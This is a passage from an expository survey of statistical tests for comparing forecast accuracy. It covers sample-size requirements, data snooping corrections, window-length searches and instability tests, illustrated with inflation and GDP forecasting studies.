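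| Correlation between the models' errors | Quarters for a 10% gap in MSE | 20% gap | 30% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,140 | 785 | 349 |
| 0.5 | 2,355 | 589 | 262 |
| 0.9 | 596 | 149 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 62 | 16 | 7 |

Correlation between the models' errors helps because an oil shock that causes equal errors in both models cancels out of the loss differential. The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because models with such similar errors rarely differ by 10 percent in MSE.

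With ten years of forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, the test detects a 10 percent gap only about 11 percent of the time. The less accurate model has the lower MSE in 23 percent of samples. The measured gap has to reach about 27 percent to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the better model overstates its true advantage by a factor of 2.7 or more. With 40 years of forecasts, the test still detects the 10 percent gap only 31 percent of the time.

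Serial correlation raises the number of quarters needed. In the earlier example of overlapping four-quarter forecasts, the long-run variance of the loss differential was 2.75 times its ordinary variance, so the number needed rises by the same factor, to about 1,640 quarters for a 10 percent gap and 410 for a 20 percent gap. Monthly data would triple the number of year-ahead forecasts, but most of the new ones would overlap with the old ones and add little information.

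The formula also assumes that the variance is known. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) checks how much this matters, using simulated interval forecasts in which one forecaster's intervals are too narrow or too wide. At the sample size where a test with a known variance has 80 percent power, the Diebold–Mariano test had 74 to 84 percent, so the formula was a good guide. A sequential method whose guarantee holds in any finite sample had only 12 to 38 percent power, and needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many observations to match the Diebold–Mariano test.

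### How large a gain has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how large a measured improvement has to be before it is significant, given the number of forecasts.

Ashley simulated pairs of error series with the same true variance. Each model's error combined a share of its own previous error with a new shock, and the two models' shocks were partly the same. He varied how strongly the errors were correlated over time and between the models. For each combination he simulated up to a million pairs, divided one sample variance by the other, and found the ratio that only 5 percent of pairs exceeded. The simulated errors had a mean of zero, so the variance ratio is in effect a ratio of MSEs. The table gives these critical ratios, with the equivalent reduction in MSE in brackets.

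| Correlation of each model's errors from one quarter to the next | Correlation between the models' errors | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.70 (41%) | 1.45 (31%) | 1.29 (22%) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.59 (37%) | 1.38 (28%) | 1.25 (20%) |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.27 (21%) | 1.18 (15%) | 1.12 (11%) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 (26%) | 1.23 (19%) | 1.16 (14%) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.81 (45%) | 1.58 (37%) | 1.40 (29%) |

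A ratio of 1.45 means that the better model's MSE is 31 percent lower, although Ashley calls it a 45 percent reduction. He appears to use the same convention in his main conclusion, that a 20 percent reduction typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. If so, the 20 percent reduction means an MSE about 17 percent lower.

These thresholds are lenient in two ways. They are for a one-sided test, in which the economist decides beforehand which model should be better. They also give the smallest measured gain that is significant, and a test would miss a true gain of that size about half the time. For 80 percent power, the true gain has to be about one and a half times the threshold.

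Ashley also tried errors with more extreme values, drawn from a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts and independent errors, the critical ratio rose from 1.70 to 2.23. When the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, it stayed at 1.27, because most of each extreme shock hit both models. Inflation models may not share large errors so evenly. In 2021–23 they all missed, but some missed by much more than others.

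Ashley then looked at real forecasts, including forecasts of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones index over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. A small time-series model had an MSE 8 percent lower than a forecast of constant growth, with a p-value of 0.22. Its MSE was 16 percent lower than that of a no-growth forecast, with a p-value of 0.06 on the Diebold–Mariano test and a median of 0.08 on Ashley's bootstrap test. The errors were uncorrelated over time, and the errors of the two forecasts in each pair had a correlation of 0.83. In simulations with those properties, the critical ratio was 1.21, or a 17 percent lower MSE, so the larger gain fell just short of it. This was an easy case because there were 24 years of one-quarter-ahead forecasts that did not overlap.

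Ashley's other example shows how a short sample can also make a result look too strong. Two models forecast US wheat consumption over the 16 quarters from 1996 to 1999, one using Kansas City wheat prices and the other Chicago prices. The Kansas City model's MSE was 19 percent lower. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.99, and the bootstrap test put the p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. But both models missed badly in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the gain fell to 15 percent and the median p-value rose to 0.08. Ashley argued that no test of the MSE made sense for these data, because such tests assume that errors in every quarter come from the same distribution. The same doubt applies to an inflation sample that includes 2022.

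### Seventy-five forecasts against a thousand

Ashley assumed that the economist knew how the errors behaved. In practice the test has to estimate this, and Shin and Schor simulated how well the various Diebold–Mariano tests do so. They adapted the rolling version of McCracken's comparison between two equally accurate forecasts, zero and an average of past observations. They used windows of 25 to 175 observations, horizons of 1, 3 and 12 periods, and evaluation samples of 25 to 1,000 forecasts, with 5,000 artificial histories for each combination.

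The table shows how often each 5 percent test wrongly rejected equal accuracy with 75 forecasts, averaged over the window lengths.

| Test | 1 period ahead | 3 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, narrow bandwidth, normal critical value | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett, wide bandwidth, normal critical value | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
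| Bartlett, wide bandwidth, fixed-b critical value | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Cosine | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

At 12 periods ahead, the original test rejected a true null hypothesis 16 percent of the time, more than three times as often as it should. Seventy-five such forecasts contain only six that don't overlap. The two tests with a wide bandwidth use the same statistic, so the difference between their rejection rates, 11.8 and 5.2 percent, comes entirely from the critical value. An economist who widens the bandwidth but keeps the critical value of 1.96 can therefore make the test less accurate, as happened at the shorter horizons. With 1,000 forecasts, every test in the table rejected between 2.4 and 6.7 percent of the time.

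Shin and Schor repeated the exercise with data in which the loss differential is autocorrelated only at lags shorter than the horizon, as the original test assumes. The test still rejected a true null 15.5 percent of the time at 12 periods ahead, because there was too little data to estimate the autocovariances.

To measure power, they made the two forecasts differ in accuracy by giving the rolling average only 25 observations, when it needed 75, 125 or 175 to match the zero forecast. They also adjusted each test's critical value so that it rejected a true null exactly 5 percent of the time. Otherwise a test could look powerful just because it rejects too often.

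| Test | 75 forecasts, 1 period ahead | 75 forecasts, 12 periods ahead | 1,000 forecasts, 1 period ahead | 1,000 forecasts, 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 8.6% | 6.6% | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Bartlett, narrow bandwidth | 10.4% | 7.6% | 76.6% | 62.8% |
| Bartlett, wide bandwidth | 12.7% | 6.8% | 80.6% | 62.7% |
| Cosine | 12.1% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 63.0% |
| Five blocks | 12.4% | 6.6% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

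With 75 forecasts, none of these tests did much better than a test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 quarterly forecasts, or 250 years of data, most of them detected the difference at least about three-quarters of the time at the shortest horizon. The block test detected it less often because it reduces the sample to five numbers.

The tests had to detect a small difference. One period ahead, the zero forecast's MSE was about 3 percent lower, according to the formula for this design in the previous section. A larger gap would have been easier to detect, but gains of this size are common in the literature. MACROCAST's typical improvement on its benchmark one month ahead was 3 percent in RMSE, or about 6 percent in MSE.

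The wide-bandwidth and cosine tests did about as well as the original test or better, so the corrections did not reduce power in this design. An economist with one short sample still has to choose a bandwidth, and wider ones generally reduce false rejections but miss more real differences. Shin and Schor's software estimates this trade-off by fitting a time-series model to the loss differentials and simulating from it. They tried it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters' unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead, against a no-change forecast. In 1987–96 the test rejected equal accuracy at every bandwidth they tried, but in 1997–2006 it did so only at a bandwidth of 1, which ignores serial correlation. Forty quarters can therefore be enough to tell two forecasts apart when one is much better.

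Low power also affects the choice of a forecasting model. Costantini and Kunst, in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, point out that adding a significance test to a backtest tends to favour the simpler model. In the rough calculation above, suppose a new model's true MSE is 10 percent lower than the benchmark's, the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and there are 40 forecasts. A forecaster who picks the model with the lower MSE in the backtest chooses correctly 77 percent of the time. One who switches from the benchmark only if the test finds a significant improvement does so 11 percent of the time. The second rule makes sense only if there is a strong reason to keep the benchmark, for example because a complicated model is expensive to run or likely to break.

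### When one forecast misses for years

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) simulates how the Diebold–Mariano test performs when a benchmark's forecasts are repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low.

In the simulations, the outcome is the sum of a constant, a predictor and random noise. One forecast uses the predictor but omits the constant. The other uses the constant but omits the predictor, so its error contains the predictor and changes slowly if the predictor does. Coroneo and Iacone controlled how slowly the predictor moves with a persistence parameter, the correlation between its values in one quarter and the next. They set the constant so that the two forecasts were either equally accurate or differed in MSE by 1.

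The table shows how often the test rejected equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. The test used the Bartlett estimate with fixed-b critical values and a bandwidth of $\sqrt{P}$, rounded down. The second column gives the difference of 1 as a percentage of the worse forecast's MSE.

| Persistence | Gap in MSE when the forecasts differ | 50 forecasts: equal accuracy | 50 forecasts: different accuracy | 100 forecasts: equal accuracy | 100 forecasts: different accuracy |
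|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.2% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 5.6% | 48.2% | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 22% | 15.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 22.9% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 38.0% | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.6% |

Power falls partly because a more persistent predictor varies more, so a fixed difference of 1 becomes a smaller percentage of the MSE. But with a persistence of 0.85 or more, the test rejected more often when the forecasts were equally accurate than when one was better, so a rejection was no longer evidence of a difference. The fixed-b critical values reduced this problem but did not remove it.

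Coroneo and Iacone found the same problem in euro-area inflation. They forecast the year-on-year rate for the 44 quarters of 2010–20 with an autoregression estimated on ten-year rolling windows. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's MSE was 0.14, compared with 1.42 for a constant 2 percent forecast, so its RMSE was less than a third as large. The autoregression has this advantage partly because three of the four quarters in the target have already happened. Four quarters ahead, when none has, its MSE was 0.71, still only half that of the 2 percent forecast.

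Yet at four quarters the fixed-b statistic, with a bandwidth of 6, was 1.90, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level. The periodogram test gave 1.59, also insignificant. Narrower bandwidths made the difference significant, but Coroneo and Iacone discarded those results because the loss differential had a correlation of 0.83 from one quarter to the next, and such tests reject too often when losses are that persistent. Inflation was below 2 percent for most of the decade, so the 44 quarters contain little more than one long forecast miss.

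An economist may therefore find it harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than to show that it beats a nearly equal one. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking how persistent the loss differential is before trusting the forecast comparison, for instance with a unit-root test, which checks whether shocks fade over time. In their example, that test could not rule out a unit root at any horizon from one to four quarters.

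### Does splitting the sample waste data?

A backtest uses the first decades of data only to estimate the model, so those decades add no forecasts to the evaluation sample. Some econometricians therefore argue that a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment helps predict inflation should skip the backtest and test unemployment's coefficient using the full sample.

Inoue and Kilian (2002) made this case in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, against a widespread belief that full-sample tests find predictability too easily. They traced the belief to work such as that of Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who held that tests of predictive ability must rely mainly on out-of-sample performance. But the critical values of ordinary t- and F-tests already allow for the better fit that a useless predictor brings, so for one comparison chosen in advance, a full-sample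 test protects against overfitting as well as a backtest does.

If researchers try many predictors and report only the best one, both full-sample and out-of-sample tests need stricter critical values. With those values, the two kinds of test are equally reliable when the predictor is useless, so the choice between them depends on power. In large-sample theory, Inoue and Kilian found that full-sample tests had more power in many cases of practical interest.

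In another rough calculation, a full-sample t-test detects a useful predictor far more often than a Diebold–Mariano test does. The calculation assumes 200 quarters of data, rolling windows of 40 quarters and a predictor whose omission raises the MSE from 1.00 to 1.05. Estimating the predictor's coefficient on 40 quarters adds about 0.025 to the MSE, so the model that includes it has an MSE of about 1.025 and forecasts slightly better than the model without it. The t-test finds the coefficient significant about 89 percent of the time, while a Diebold–Mariano test on the 160 one-quarter-ahead forecasts rejects equal accuracy about 9 percent of the time.

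However, the t-test shows only that the predictor is useful in principle. If it were half as useful, including it would not improve the forecasts, but the t-test would still be significant about 61 percent of the time.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, made a similar complaint about the use of his own test. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, but much of the later literature used it to compare models through backtests. He argued that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models, and that backtests don't protect particularly well against overfitting. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in a published comment, noted that the test would have been much less successful if economists had used it only on judgemental forecasts such as surveys, because so few of those forecasts exist.

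The main argument for backtests is that economic relationships change, but Inoue and Kilian's 2002 power comparison assumes that the predictor's coefficient stays the same throughout the sample. The journal version, Inoue and Kilian (2005), concludes that unmodelled structural change isn't a plausible reason why full-sample tests find predictability more often. That conclusion applies when the rest of the model changes and the predictor is useless throughout. It doesn't cover a predictor that was useful and then stopped being so, which is what many economists think happened to unemployment in the 1980s.

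A full-sample test can be badly misleading in that case. Suppose a predictor was strong for the first 100 quarters, when omitting it would have raised the MSE by 20 percent, and then became useless for the next 100. It would still be significant in a t-test on all 200 quarters more than 80 percent of the time. A backtest scored separately on the later quarters would show that the model with the predictor no longer forecast better. Clark and McCracken's finding for the output gap fits this pattern, because the coefficient was highly significant but the forecasts were not consistently better.

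An economist can also test directly for a change in the coefficient, which uses all the data without a backtest. A full-sample test combined with a stability test is therefore usually stronger for questions about what drives inflation, as opposed to which forecasting method to use.

### Splitting the score into parts

If the sample can't grow, an economist can try to get more out of it by testing something narrower than overall accuracy. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split each forecaster's average score into three parts:

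$$\text{MSE} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

They regress the outcomes on the forecasts to get the best linear correction of those forecasts. *Miscalibration* is how much the correction lowers the MSE. *Discrimination* is how much lower the MSE of the corrected forecasts is than that of a constant forecast equal to the average outcome, so it measures how well the forecaster can tell high-inflation years from low ones. *Uncertainty* is the MSE of that constant forecast, which is the same for all forecasters.

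For example, suppose the outcome has a variance of 4. Forecaster A predicts most of its movements but is always 1 point too high. A's miscalibration is 1 and its discrimination is 3, so its MSE is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. Forecaster B has no bias but predicts less of the movement, with a miscalibration of 0 and a discrimination of 2, so its MSE is also 2. A test of equal accuracy would have no difference to detect, although a user who knew about A's bias could correct it and would much prefer A.

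Dimitriadis and Puke tested each part separately, allowing for the uncertainty in the regression. In simulations with 500 forecasts, when the whole difference between two forecasters lay in one part, their tests rejected more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, whose statistic includes the noise from both parts. When the null hypothesis was true, their tests rejected it no more than the intended 10 percent of the time. But 500 quarterly forecasts span 125 years, so these simulations show little about how the tests behave in samples of 40 or 80 quarters.

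They also compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the Michigan survey of consumers, using year-ahead forecasts of US CPI inflation from the third quarter of 1982 to the end of 2020. Over the 154 quarters, the professionals had the lower MSE, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284). The two surveys were about equally well calibrated. The professionals discriminated better (p = 0.037), and for the consumers the test could not reject the hypothesis of no discrimination.

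This is plausible, since professionals follow the data more closely, and it is more informative than the overall comparison. But the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because testing the total and two parts gives three chances of a significant result. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by three, to 0.11. The sample also leaves out the surge of 2021–23, when the ability to tell high inflation from low mattered most.

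Better discrimination doesn't mean the forecasts were more accurate as published. The regression that corrects them uses the whole sample, so nobody could have applied the same correction at the time. Ang and colleagues found that adjusting survey forecasts for past bias made them worse.

### Pooling countries and series

The other way to gain power is to add data from other countries. If the same two methods forecast inflation in eight countries, there are eight loss differentials every quarter instead of one. How much this helps depends on the correlation between them. For *N* countries whose loss differentials all have a correlation of *c* with one another, the average has as little noise as the average of

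$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

independent countries. The table applies this to eight countries and the earlier example, in which the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9.

| Correlation between countries' loss differentials | Equivalent number of independent countries | Quarters for a 10% gap in MSE | Quarters for a 20% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 75 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 231 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 336 | 84 |
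| 0.8 | 1.2 | 492 | 123 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between countries, even a hundred countries would provide less information than two independent ones. Inflation in rich countries often moves together, and it did so most strongly in 2021–22. Those quarters also have the largest squared errors, which dominate the average. Pooling countries therefore probably helps most in calm periods, when the differences between models are smallest.

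The correlation between economies' results also matters when counting wins. In Diron and Mojon's main test, the inflation target was more accurate than all its rivals eight quarters ahead in seven of eight economies. If the target and the random walk were equally accurate and the economies independent, the target would beat the random walk in at least seven economies only 3.5 percent of the time. The correlation makes such a result much more likely, because a decade of stable inflation can favour a constant forecast in all the economies at once.

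A simple way to pool countries without overstating the evidence is to average their loss differentials in each quarter and run the usual test on that single series. If the differentials move together across countries, the average stays noisy and the standard error reflects this. Treating every country and quarter as a separate observation would then make the standard error far too small.

Pooling price indexes within one country adds even less information, since the CPI, the core CPI and the PCE deflator cover many of the same goods and respond to the same shocks. A pooled test also measures only the average change in forecast accuracy across countries or series. If unemployment improved forecasts in some countries and worsened them in others, that average could be close to zero and would be a poor guide to any one country. A central bank would then have to judge how similar its economy is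 to the others.

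## Searching over models, windows and periods

With only 40 quarters of forecasts, a test will usually fail to show that a new model beats the benchmark. The economist can wait ten years for more data, or can immediately try another predictor, a longer estimation window or a later start date. Econometricians call this repeated use of one data set *data snooping*. Each attempt may be reasonable, but a useless model passes a 5 percent test one time in twenty, so an economist who tries enough useless models will probably find one that passes.

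Suppose an economist tests 20 useless models at the 5 percent level and the results are independent. The chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Real forecasting models tend to miss in the same periods, which lowers this chance. If each pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 34 percent.

Searching also exaggerates the gains. In the previous section's rough calculation, with 40 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9 between the models' errors, the standard error of the gap in MSE was about 14 percent. If 20 models were no more accurate than the benchmark and their results were independent, the best result would on average be 1.87 standard errors better than the benchmark. That model's MSE would look 26 percent lower, and its RMSE 14 percent lower.

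### Testing the best of many models

The simplest correction for testing many models, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 models has to pass at 0.25 percent. This is too strict when the models are similar, because 20 versions of one Phillips curve don't give 20 independent chances of a lucky result.

Halbert White's *reality check* (2000) allows for the similarity. It tests whether the best of *m* models is better than the benchmark:

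1. For each model, average the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss over the *P* quarters.
2. Multiply the largest of these averages by $\sqrt{P}$.
3. Build an artificial sample of *P* quarters by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters at random, with repeats. Use the same quarters for every model, so that models with similar errors keep them.
4. Average each model's differentials in the artificial sample, subtract its average from the real sample, and again keep the largest result, multiplied by $\sqrt{P}$. The subtraction removes any real advantage, leaving only luck.
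5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial results that exceed the real one.

One weakness is that step 4 treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark. Adding a few very poor models with erratic errors raises the artificial maximums and can keep the test from detecting a good one. Peter Hansen's test of *superior predictive ability* (2005) divides each average by its standard error, so erratic models have less influence. It also stops treating a model as the benchmark's equal if its record is much too poor for that to be plausible.

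Both tests need a complete list of the models tried. According to *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), the number of models tried is often unknown in machine learning because the search adapts as it goes. It is also unknown when an economist tries several versions of a regression and records only one.

### The model confidence set

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced a method that needs no benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the economist removes the worst performer and tests the rest, continuing until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the surviving set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The repeated testing does not accumulate false rejections, because it stops the first time the test fails to reject.

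The size of the set shows how informative the data are. A long, informative sample might leave one model, while a short one might leave nearly all of them.

Hansen and colleagues applied the method to Stock and Watson's 1999 inflation forecasts. For the early period, when inflation was volatile, the set contained relatively few models. The calmer period from 1984 gave little information about which model was best. Even so, the forecast that repeats the latest month's inflation rate was not in the set for either period. When they added Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast, which repeats the past year's rate, it had the lowest MSE in the later period. Stock and Watson had therefore disagreed with Atkeson and Ohanian about no-change forecasts largely because they had tested different ones. But the lowest MSE is only weak evidence that Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast is the best, because the models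 are hard to tell apart in the later data.

### A few nested models

Inflation studies often compare an autoregression with a handful of larger models that contain it. The reality check works badly here because it uses the raw difference in MSE, which favours the smaller model when the extra predictors are useless. Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, instead calculate the Clark–West statistic, which adjusts for this bias, for each larger model and keep the largest. To find the critical value, they draw 50,000 sets of random numbers from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the statistics, and record the largest number in each set.

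With two larger models, the 10 percent critical value is 1.632 if their statistics are uncorrelated and 1.493 if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 1, the two tests are identical and the critical value is the usual 1.282.

In Hubrich and West's simulations, their test at the 10 percent level rejected a true null hypothesis 7.1 percent of the time in the median design, compared with 2.2 percent for the reality check. It also detected useful predictors much more often. With four larger models, a 40-quarter window and 100 forecasts, it detected them 67 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the reality check.

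They then used rolling windows to forecast twelve-month US consumer price inflation one month ahead. In one comparison, each of four models added past inflation in one component of the index to an autoregression. In the other, two of the models used industrial production growth and the change in unemployment instead of food and energy prices. The table gives each model's RMSE relative to the autoregression and its Clark–West statistic.

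| Added predictor | 1970–83: relative RMSE | 1970–83: statistic | 1984–2004: relative RMSE | 1984–2004: statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices | 1.039 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 1.86 |
| Energy prices | 1.029 | 0.89 | 1.097 | −0.03 |
| Other goods prices | 1.016 | 1.74 | 1.048 | 0.29 |
| Services prices | 0.986 | 2.31 | 1.027 | −0.46 |
| Industrial production growth | 0.987 | 2.01 | 1.046 | −0.05 |
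| Change in unemployment | 0.974 | 3.44 | 1.024 | 1.87 |

For 1970–83, the largest statistic in each comparison exceeded the joint critical value of about 1.9, so at least one predictor was useful. For 1984–2004, neither food prices nor unemployment passed the joint tests, which had critical values of 1.92 and 1.93, although both would have seemed useful if each model had been tested separately against 1.282.

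Hubrich and West concluded that none of these predictors improved on forecasts from past inflation alone after 1984. That is a little too strong, since both test statistics fell just short of significance. The relative RMSEs are better evidence for a forecaster. The food model's RMSE was 0.1 percent lower than the benchmark's, and the unemployment model's was 2.4 percent higher.

Hubrich and West used the change in unemployment instead of its level because the change gave a lower RMSE. Even in this careful study, the critical value allows for the four models in the comparison but not for the discarded model that used the level.

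### Window length as a hidden search

A forecaster who tries estimation windows of 40, 60, 80 and 100 quarters and reports the best one has compared four forecasting methods. Windows are easy to leave out when counting the methods tried, because a window doesn't look like a model.

The best window length depends on how recently the economy changed and by how much. In this invented example, a series varies randomly around its average with a variance of 1, and the average shifted 20 quarters ago. The forecaster predicts the average of the last *R* quarters. Estimation noise adds 1/*R* to the MSE, and windows longer than 20 quarters also include data from before the shift. The table shows how much higher the MSE is than that of a forecaster who knows the current average.

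| Window | No shift | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 quarters | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 40 quarters | 2.5% | 4.1% | 27.5% |
| 80 quarters | 1.3% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| 160 quarters | 0.6% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

The longest window is best if there was no shift, and the shortest is best by a wide margin if the shift was large. After a small shift, all four windows are within 1.3 points of each other. A backtest of ordinary length cannot detect differences that small, so which window wins will mostly depend on luck.

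Some forecasters use the data to set the window length, shortening it when a test suggests a break. In simulations with several kinds of break, Hall and colleagues found that this helped little unless inflation switched between stationary and non-stationary behaviour, and that existing rolling-window procedures are poorly suited to giving early warning of such a switch. For most purposes, fixing the length in advance loses little accuracy and removes the temptation to try several lengths and report the best result.

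An economist can also test across window lengths. Rossi and Inoue (2012) calculate the test statistic for every window in a wide range and use either the largest or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. This protects against picking a window that gives a good result by chance, and against dismissing a useful predictor because the one window tried was too short or too long.

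Choosing the date of the first forecast raises the same problem. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, note that many studies use about two-thirds of the data or more for estimation before the first forecast, usually without explaining why. They suggest starting as early as possible and giving less weight to errors from forecasts with noisy estimates. If the model is a simple average, a forecast based on 10 quarters gets 92 percent of the weight of one based on 100. In their small-sample simulations, this picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual method. The weights allow for estimation noise but not for changes in the economy, so they don't help if the early quarters followed a different relationship.

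A search does much less harm if it takes place inside the backtest. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, the July 2026 study of British prices, chose among 49 combinations of settings for its machine-learning model. At each date, it used the combination with the lowest average error over the 48 most recent months with known outcomes. A forecaster could have done this at the time, and a bad choice shows up in the next forecast error.

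### When accuracy changes over time

Some models forecast well only in certain periods, as Phillips curves seem to, but picking out the good years afterwards is another search. Giacomini and Rossi's *fluctuation test* (2010) allows for that search:

1. Choose a fixed span, such as 30 percent of the evaluation sample.
2. Calculate the average loss differential over that span, move the span forward one quarter and repeat until the end.
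3. Multiply each average by the square root of the span's length, and divide by the long-run standard deviation estimated from the full sample.
4. Reject equal accuracy if the largest of these statistics, ignoring signs, exceeds a special critical value.

For a 30 percent span, the 5 percent critical value is 3.01, compared with about 2 for the Diebold–Mariano test. The value is higher because it accounts for looking at every span.

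Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026), in *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability over a very short time*, studied comparisons in which the models differ for only a quarter or two. In their 2024 working paper, they ran simulations with 80 forecasts in which one forecaster's information becomes less precise. When the noise in that information had four times its usual variance over the last 20 quarters, the fluctuation test detected the difference 88 percent of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 55 percent. When the variance was only doubled, but for the whole sample, the fluctuation test detected the difference 66 percent of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 93 percent. When the variance was eight times its usual level in a single quarter, neither test detected the difference more than 4 percent of the time.

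#### How one quarter can ruin a test

Iacone and colleagues proved that a single enormous shock can remove all the power of a full-sample test. Suppose the loss differential is *D* in one quarter and negligible in the other *P* − 1. The average is *D*/*P*. The standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{P}$, because the same quarter causes nearly all the variation. The test statistic is then

$$\sqrt{P}\times\frac{D/P}{D/\sqrt{P}} = 1.$$

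However large *D* is, the statistic stays near 1 and the test doesn't reject.

The shock also obscures evidence from the other quarters. For example, if one forecast is better by 0.5 on average over 80 quarters, with a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is about 4.5. If its advantage in one of those quarters were instead 100, the statistic would fall to about 1.4, even though its average advantage would be larger.

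The same thing happened when Iacone and colleagues extended a test of the Survey of Professional Forecasters into 2020. They compared the survey's current-quarter forecasts of US nominal GDP growth with a deliberately poor benchmark, a forecast of no growth. Over 2000–2019, the survey's RMSE was 22 percent of the benchmark's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 7.27 in the survey's favour. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered the relative RMSE to 16 percent, but the statistic fell to 1.92, just below its critical value of 2.03. The fluctuation statistic fell from 5.83 to 2.49 and was no longer significant either.

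When the date of the disturbance is known, they use the Andrews (2003) test, which checks whether the loss differentials in the suspect quarters are further from the average than those in normal quarters usually are. When the date isn't known, they split the sample in two and check whether the largest squared differential in the later part exceeds the largest in the earlier part. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm equals the later part's share of the sample. With three quarters of 2020 out of 83, that is 3.6 percent. The largest differential in 2020 was about 16 times the largest of the previous 20 years.

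Both methods identify quarters that don't belong in the same average as the rest, but neither shows which forecast is better in general. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such quarters out of the comparison. This makes sense for GDP in 2020, when output collapsed and recovered within months. It is less suitable for inflation, because the surge lasted two or three years and central banks particularly want to know which models cope with surges.

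Full-sample tests can also miss a difference in accuracy that is concentrated in a longer episode. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one forecast is better by the same large amount in each of the ten quarters of an inflation surge, and that the differences in the other 70 quarters of the sample are negligible. With a Bartlett bandwidth of 12, the statistic is about 1.3, below the fixed-b critical value of 2.4. The test treats the ten quarters as roughly one event, which fairly reflects how little they show about the next surge but hides how much better the forecast was in this one. Reporting the errors separately for the surge and the calm years, with the dates of both, is more informative than pooling them or excluding the surge.

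### The search for good spells in British prices

The fluctuation test requires the economist to fix the length of the span, and it rejects too often when the span is very short. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* developed a *scan test* that searches over start dates, lengths and forecast horizons together.

The study uses the individual prices behind the UK consumer price index, about 90,000 a month from 1996 to 2024. Because products enter and leave the data, it summarizes each month's price changes in 11 broad categories, such as food. For each category it records the share of prices that didn't change, the average change among the rest, and nine points from the distribution of those changes. Twelve months of these figures give 1,452 predictors. Gradient-boosted trees, trained on ten-year rolling windows, use them to forecast monthly inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. The main benchmark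 is the seasonal ARIMA model.

The scan test works as follows:

1. For each of the 215 months from January 2007 to November 2024, and for each horizon, subtract the microdata forecast's absolute error from the benchmark's.
2. Add up these differences over every run of 6 to 12 consecutive months and scale each total, mainly by the length of the run. There are 1,449 runs and 24 horizons, which makes 34,776 totals.
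3. Keep the largest.
4. Multiply the deviations from each run's average by random numbers, which removes any real advantage, and repeat the whole search. Do this 4,999 times and count how often the result exceeds the real one.

The test rejected the null hypothesis that the microdata forecast is no better than the benchmark in any month at any horizon (p = 0.041). A test on the full sample, which searched only over horizons, gave a p-value of 0.152. The microdata forecast was therefore better than the benchmark for at least one period, but there was no clear evidence that it was better over the whole 18 years.

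Its record fits this at other horizons as well as at twelve months. Its average absolute error was higher than the benchmark's at all 24 horizons in 2015–19 but lower at 23 of them in 2020–24, by up to about 40 percent at the longest horizons.

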